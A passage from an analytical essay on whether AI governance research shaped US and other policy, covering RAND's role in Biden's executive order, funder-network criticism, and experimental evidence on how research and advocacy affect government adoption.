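| Federal funding condition for DNA screening, 2023 | Weak | Moderate | A scientific advisory board had recommended it in 2006, but the government did not act for 17 years |
| Incident reporting in California, 2025 | Weak | Moderate | The governor's expert group recommended it, but other industries already had similar duties |
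| British AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Weak | Moderate | The taskforce existed before the closest proposal, and researchers then helped to run it |

For five of the six levers, there is stronger evidence that people influenced the policy than that papers did. This may be partly because officials remember a colleague who argued for a policy, but may not remember which paper made it seem reasonable.

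Most of the evidence about RAND comes from a hostile source. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny to demand an account of RAND's part in the order, which he described as a plan to control speech (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz cited reporting by *Politico* that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on AI safety. RAND's spokesperson had said that it provided initial recommendations for some provisions. The two accounts differ only in how much RAND contributed to the text.

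Cruz also wrote that the order captured all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. But Alstott testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, and RAND was helping with it, so he may have been recommending measures he knew were already in the draft.

### Why this matters for prediction

Adoption is still useful evidence for a funder when the authors helped to bring it about. A lever's tractability depends on the effort put into it, which here included the authors' work inside government. If the same people propose another lever and can get similar jobs, their record is a good reason to support them, but a much weaker reason to trust a list by someone without such access.

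Muehlhauser's 12 ideas have a version of this problem. He led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, which funded RAND, and RAND helped to draft Biden's order. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk in April 2023, the month he published his list. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) shows that he also recommended a $10.5 million gift to RAND that October, but that money came too late to pay for work on the order, and Matheny allocated it to several purposes, including a centre for research on China. The list's half point for federal reporting on frontier models comes from Biden's order, so it isn't independent confirmation of his judgement.

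Adoption by governments with no loyalty to the researchers is better confirmation. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order but later tied federal research money to DNA screening and limited China's remote access to chips. Its officials thought these levers were worth using even though they distrusted the people behind the earlier policies. By then, however, both levers were well known, so anyone could have proposed them.

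### The case that a network of funders steered US policy

Critics on the left were the first to make the accusation, arguing in 2023 that "longtermists", who give great moral weight to the far future, had helped push Washington into a new cold war with China through the chip controls. They pointed to the careers of Matheny and Khan, and to Matheny's advice to Congress in 2020 that allies should jointly restrict chipmaking equipment. That advice supports the claim that longtermists influenced the equipment controls, but those controls are the part of the policy most likely to have been adopted anyway.

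*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), an article in *Politico*, reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology experts in government. More than a dozen AI fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, one of them in the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was then proposing to license advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had also given CSET $97 million and had personal and financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

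Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon she feared that the focus on catastrophe would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, whom Bordelon also interviewed, objected that fellows could help write laws that affected their funder's interests.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their belief in long-term risks, or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in selecting or placing fellows. However, a document it last updated in August 2022 said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it valued ideological diversity. RAND and CSET said that funders did not control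 their conclusions, and Senate offices said that the senators made their own decisions.

Documents released in 2026 give a clearer picture of one appointment. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House under a law that lets universities and non-profits lend staff to the government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a shared funder doesn't show that the funder gave instructions. (It also reports that Trump rescinded the chip export rule, which is true of the 2025 Diffusion rule but not of the 2022 controls.)

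Licensing is a useful test of the network's power. In April 2023 Alstott wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. Matheny argued for licensing before a House committee and in the *Washington Post*, and Paul Scharre, a researcher at another think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, also supported it, but Congress never passed it. The network was also divided, since Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners".

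The critics are therefore right that the network had access to policymakers, but it did not control policy. Its clearest successes, the chip controls and Biden's order, came from the executive branch, where a few well-placed officials can write a policy. It achieved much less in Congress, even though it had placed many of its fellows there. The complaint about disclosure doesn't depend on how much the network achieved, because voters and legislators have good reason to want to know who pays the people drafting their laws.

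### What experiments show about research and policy

Case histories can't show how often research changes policy, because nobody can observe what the same government would have done without the research. Experiments with many local governments provide better evidence.

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors who attended a 2016 convention to a 45-minute session about trials of reminder letters, which had persuaded more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% attended. Surveyors phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent reminders.

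A direct comparison of mayors who attended with those who did not would mislead, since keener mayors were probably more likely to attend. Hjort and colleagues compared everyone they invited with everyone they did not, and then adjusted for attendance:

effect of attending = (adoption if invited − adoption if not invited) ÷ (attendance if invited − attendance if not invited)

Attending raised adoption by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of about 32%. That is roughly one extra adoption for every ten mayors who attended, or one for every 26 invited. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from about zero to 21 points.

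This is good evidence that research can change what a government does, but it only partly applies to national AI policy. The letters were cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and a mayor could adopt them without asking a legislature. A president who already has the legal power to restrict exports is in a somewhat similar position, but Congress is not. The mayors also heard results from real trials, presented by an organisation they trusted. Nobody has run a trial of licensing frontier models, so strategy researchers can usually offer only arguments. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a bare recommendation would have worked as well as the evidence did. If it would have, the lack of trials would matter less for strategy researchers.

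Strong evidence seems to matter surprisingly little, even to governments that helped produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists between 2015 and 2019. The trials tested small changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid fine. The cities later adopted the tested version after 27% of the trials.

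| Feature of the trial | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| The new version appeared to do worse | 25% |
| It appeared to do better, but the result was not statistically significant | 25% |
| It did better, and the result was statistically significant | 30% |
| The city staff member on the trial had since left | 19% |
| The staff member still worked there | 33% |
| The city had not sent a similar message before | 12% (6 of 52) |
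| The trial changed a message that the city already sent | 67% (14 of 21) |

The last two rows differ by 55 points, but the academics and behavioural scientists whom DellaVigna and colleagues asked to predict the results expected a gap of only 11. Their forecast of the overall adoption rate, 32%, was fairly accurate, but they badly underestimated the best predictor of which trials a city would adopt.

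DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter has staff and a routine for it, so changing the wording takes little work. A new letter needs someone to keep sending it after the trial ends. In a follow-up survey, city employees said it would help most if leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful factors.

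The city results have some parallels in AI policy. The chip controls and New York's deadline for incident reports both followed existing rules, whereas a licensing agency would have been new, like the letter that nobody had sent before. But the cities had cleared the political and legal obstacles before each trial began, and most AI proposals fail at those obstacles. The city results are therefore a better guide to whether an agency will continue a policy than to whether a legislature will pass it.

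### Would the policies have come anyway?

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *How long do policy changes matter*, studied more than 800 US state policies that passed or failed in referendums since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A policy that won 50.1% of the vote should be much like one that won 49.9%, so later differences between the two groups are mostly due to whether the policy passed.

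A century later, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed within a few decades, and then the numbers levelled off. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found that towns also tried again after narrowly rejecting land conservation proposals, later holding about 0.5 more referendums.

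Freitas-Groff's results suggest that, at least when the vote was close, a policy won by a campaign usually would not have come eventually without it, though people often dismiss campaigns' successes by saying it would have. He thinks this is because people stop paying attention. After a vote, few of them have any reason to reopen the question, so the result stays in place whether or not voters would still choose it.

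His findings apply less well to AI policy than the headline figures suggest. Policies persisted less when they were likely to attract more interest after the vote, and public interest in AI has grown quickly. He found that policies that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form, and California's two bills on frontier models followed that pattern. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. The study also covers only policies that reached the ballot, so it measures the effect of the final vote, not whether a policy would have reached the ballot without the researcher who first proposed it.

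### Are ideas or advocates scarcer?

If research rarely changes policy by itself, the field may have too many researchers. In 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington advocacy group, used the websites of US AI governance organisations to count about 200 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates. He argued that research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so a large research staff is wasted when there are few advocates to use its work. He also listed 11 "orphaned" policies, including an antitrust waiver and insurance requirements, that researchers had proposed but nobody had turned into a finished draft and taken to officials.

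A reader of that list replied that a field should propose many more policies than it drafts, because some ideas that seem promising turn out to be impractical or harmful, and each stage of work should remove more of them. On a quick look, he thought only about four of the 11 were clearly good. The director agreed that the field could propose five or ten times as many ideas as it drafts, but he objected to spending five or ten times as much effort on proposing them, because drafting is harder. So they mostly disagreed about how much work it takes to discover that an idea is bad. A lot of research before drafting is easier to justify when a policy could backfire, as a flawed licensing law might.

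The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, took the argument further in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He gives DNA screening as one example of a known measure that governments have been slow to require. He also cites a count of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society groups. He would like at least as many advocates as researchers, perhaps three times as many.

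Both men ran organisations that do advocacy, and the CeSIA post tells readers to discount its argument for that reason. Its evidence is mixed. It cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that officials need to hear the same message many times from different people. It also concedes that Anthropic's Mythos model may have done more to alert politicians to cyber risks than all the civil society groups combined. The Center for AI Policy held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and got changes into three draft bills, but its main proposal, a licensing law, made no progress. It closed in 2025 when its funding ran out.

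The survey of city employees supports the claim that leaders' priorities matter more than further evidence. But the ratio of researchers to advocates excludes government employees, so it leaves out the route that worked best for chip controls, in which researchers took government jobs. Buchanan, Khan and Matheny would have been counted as researchers only until they joined the White House.
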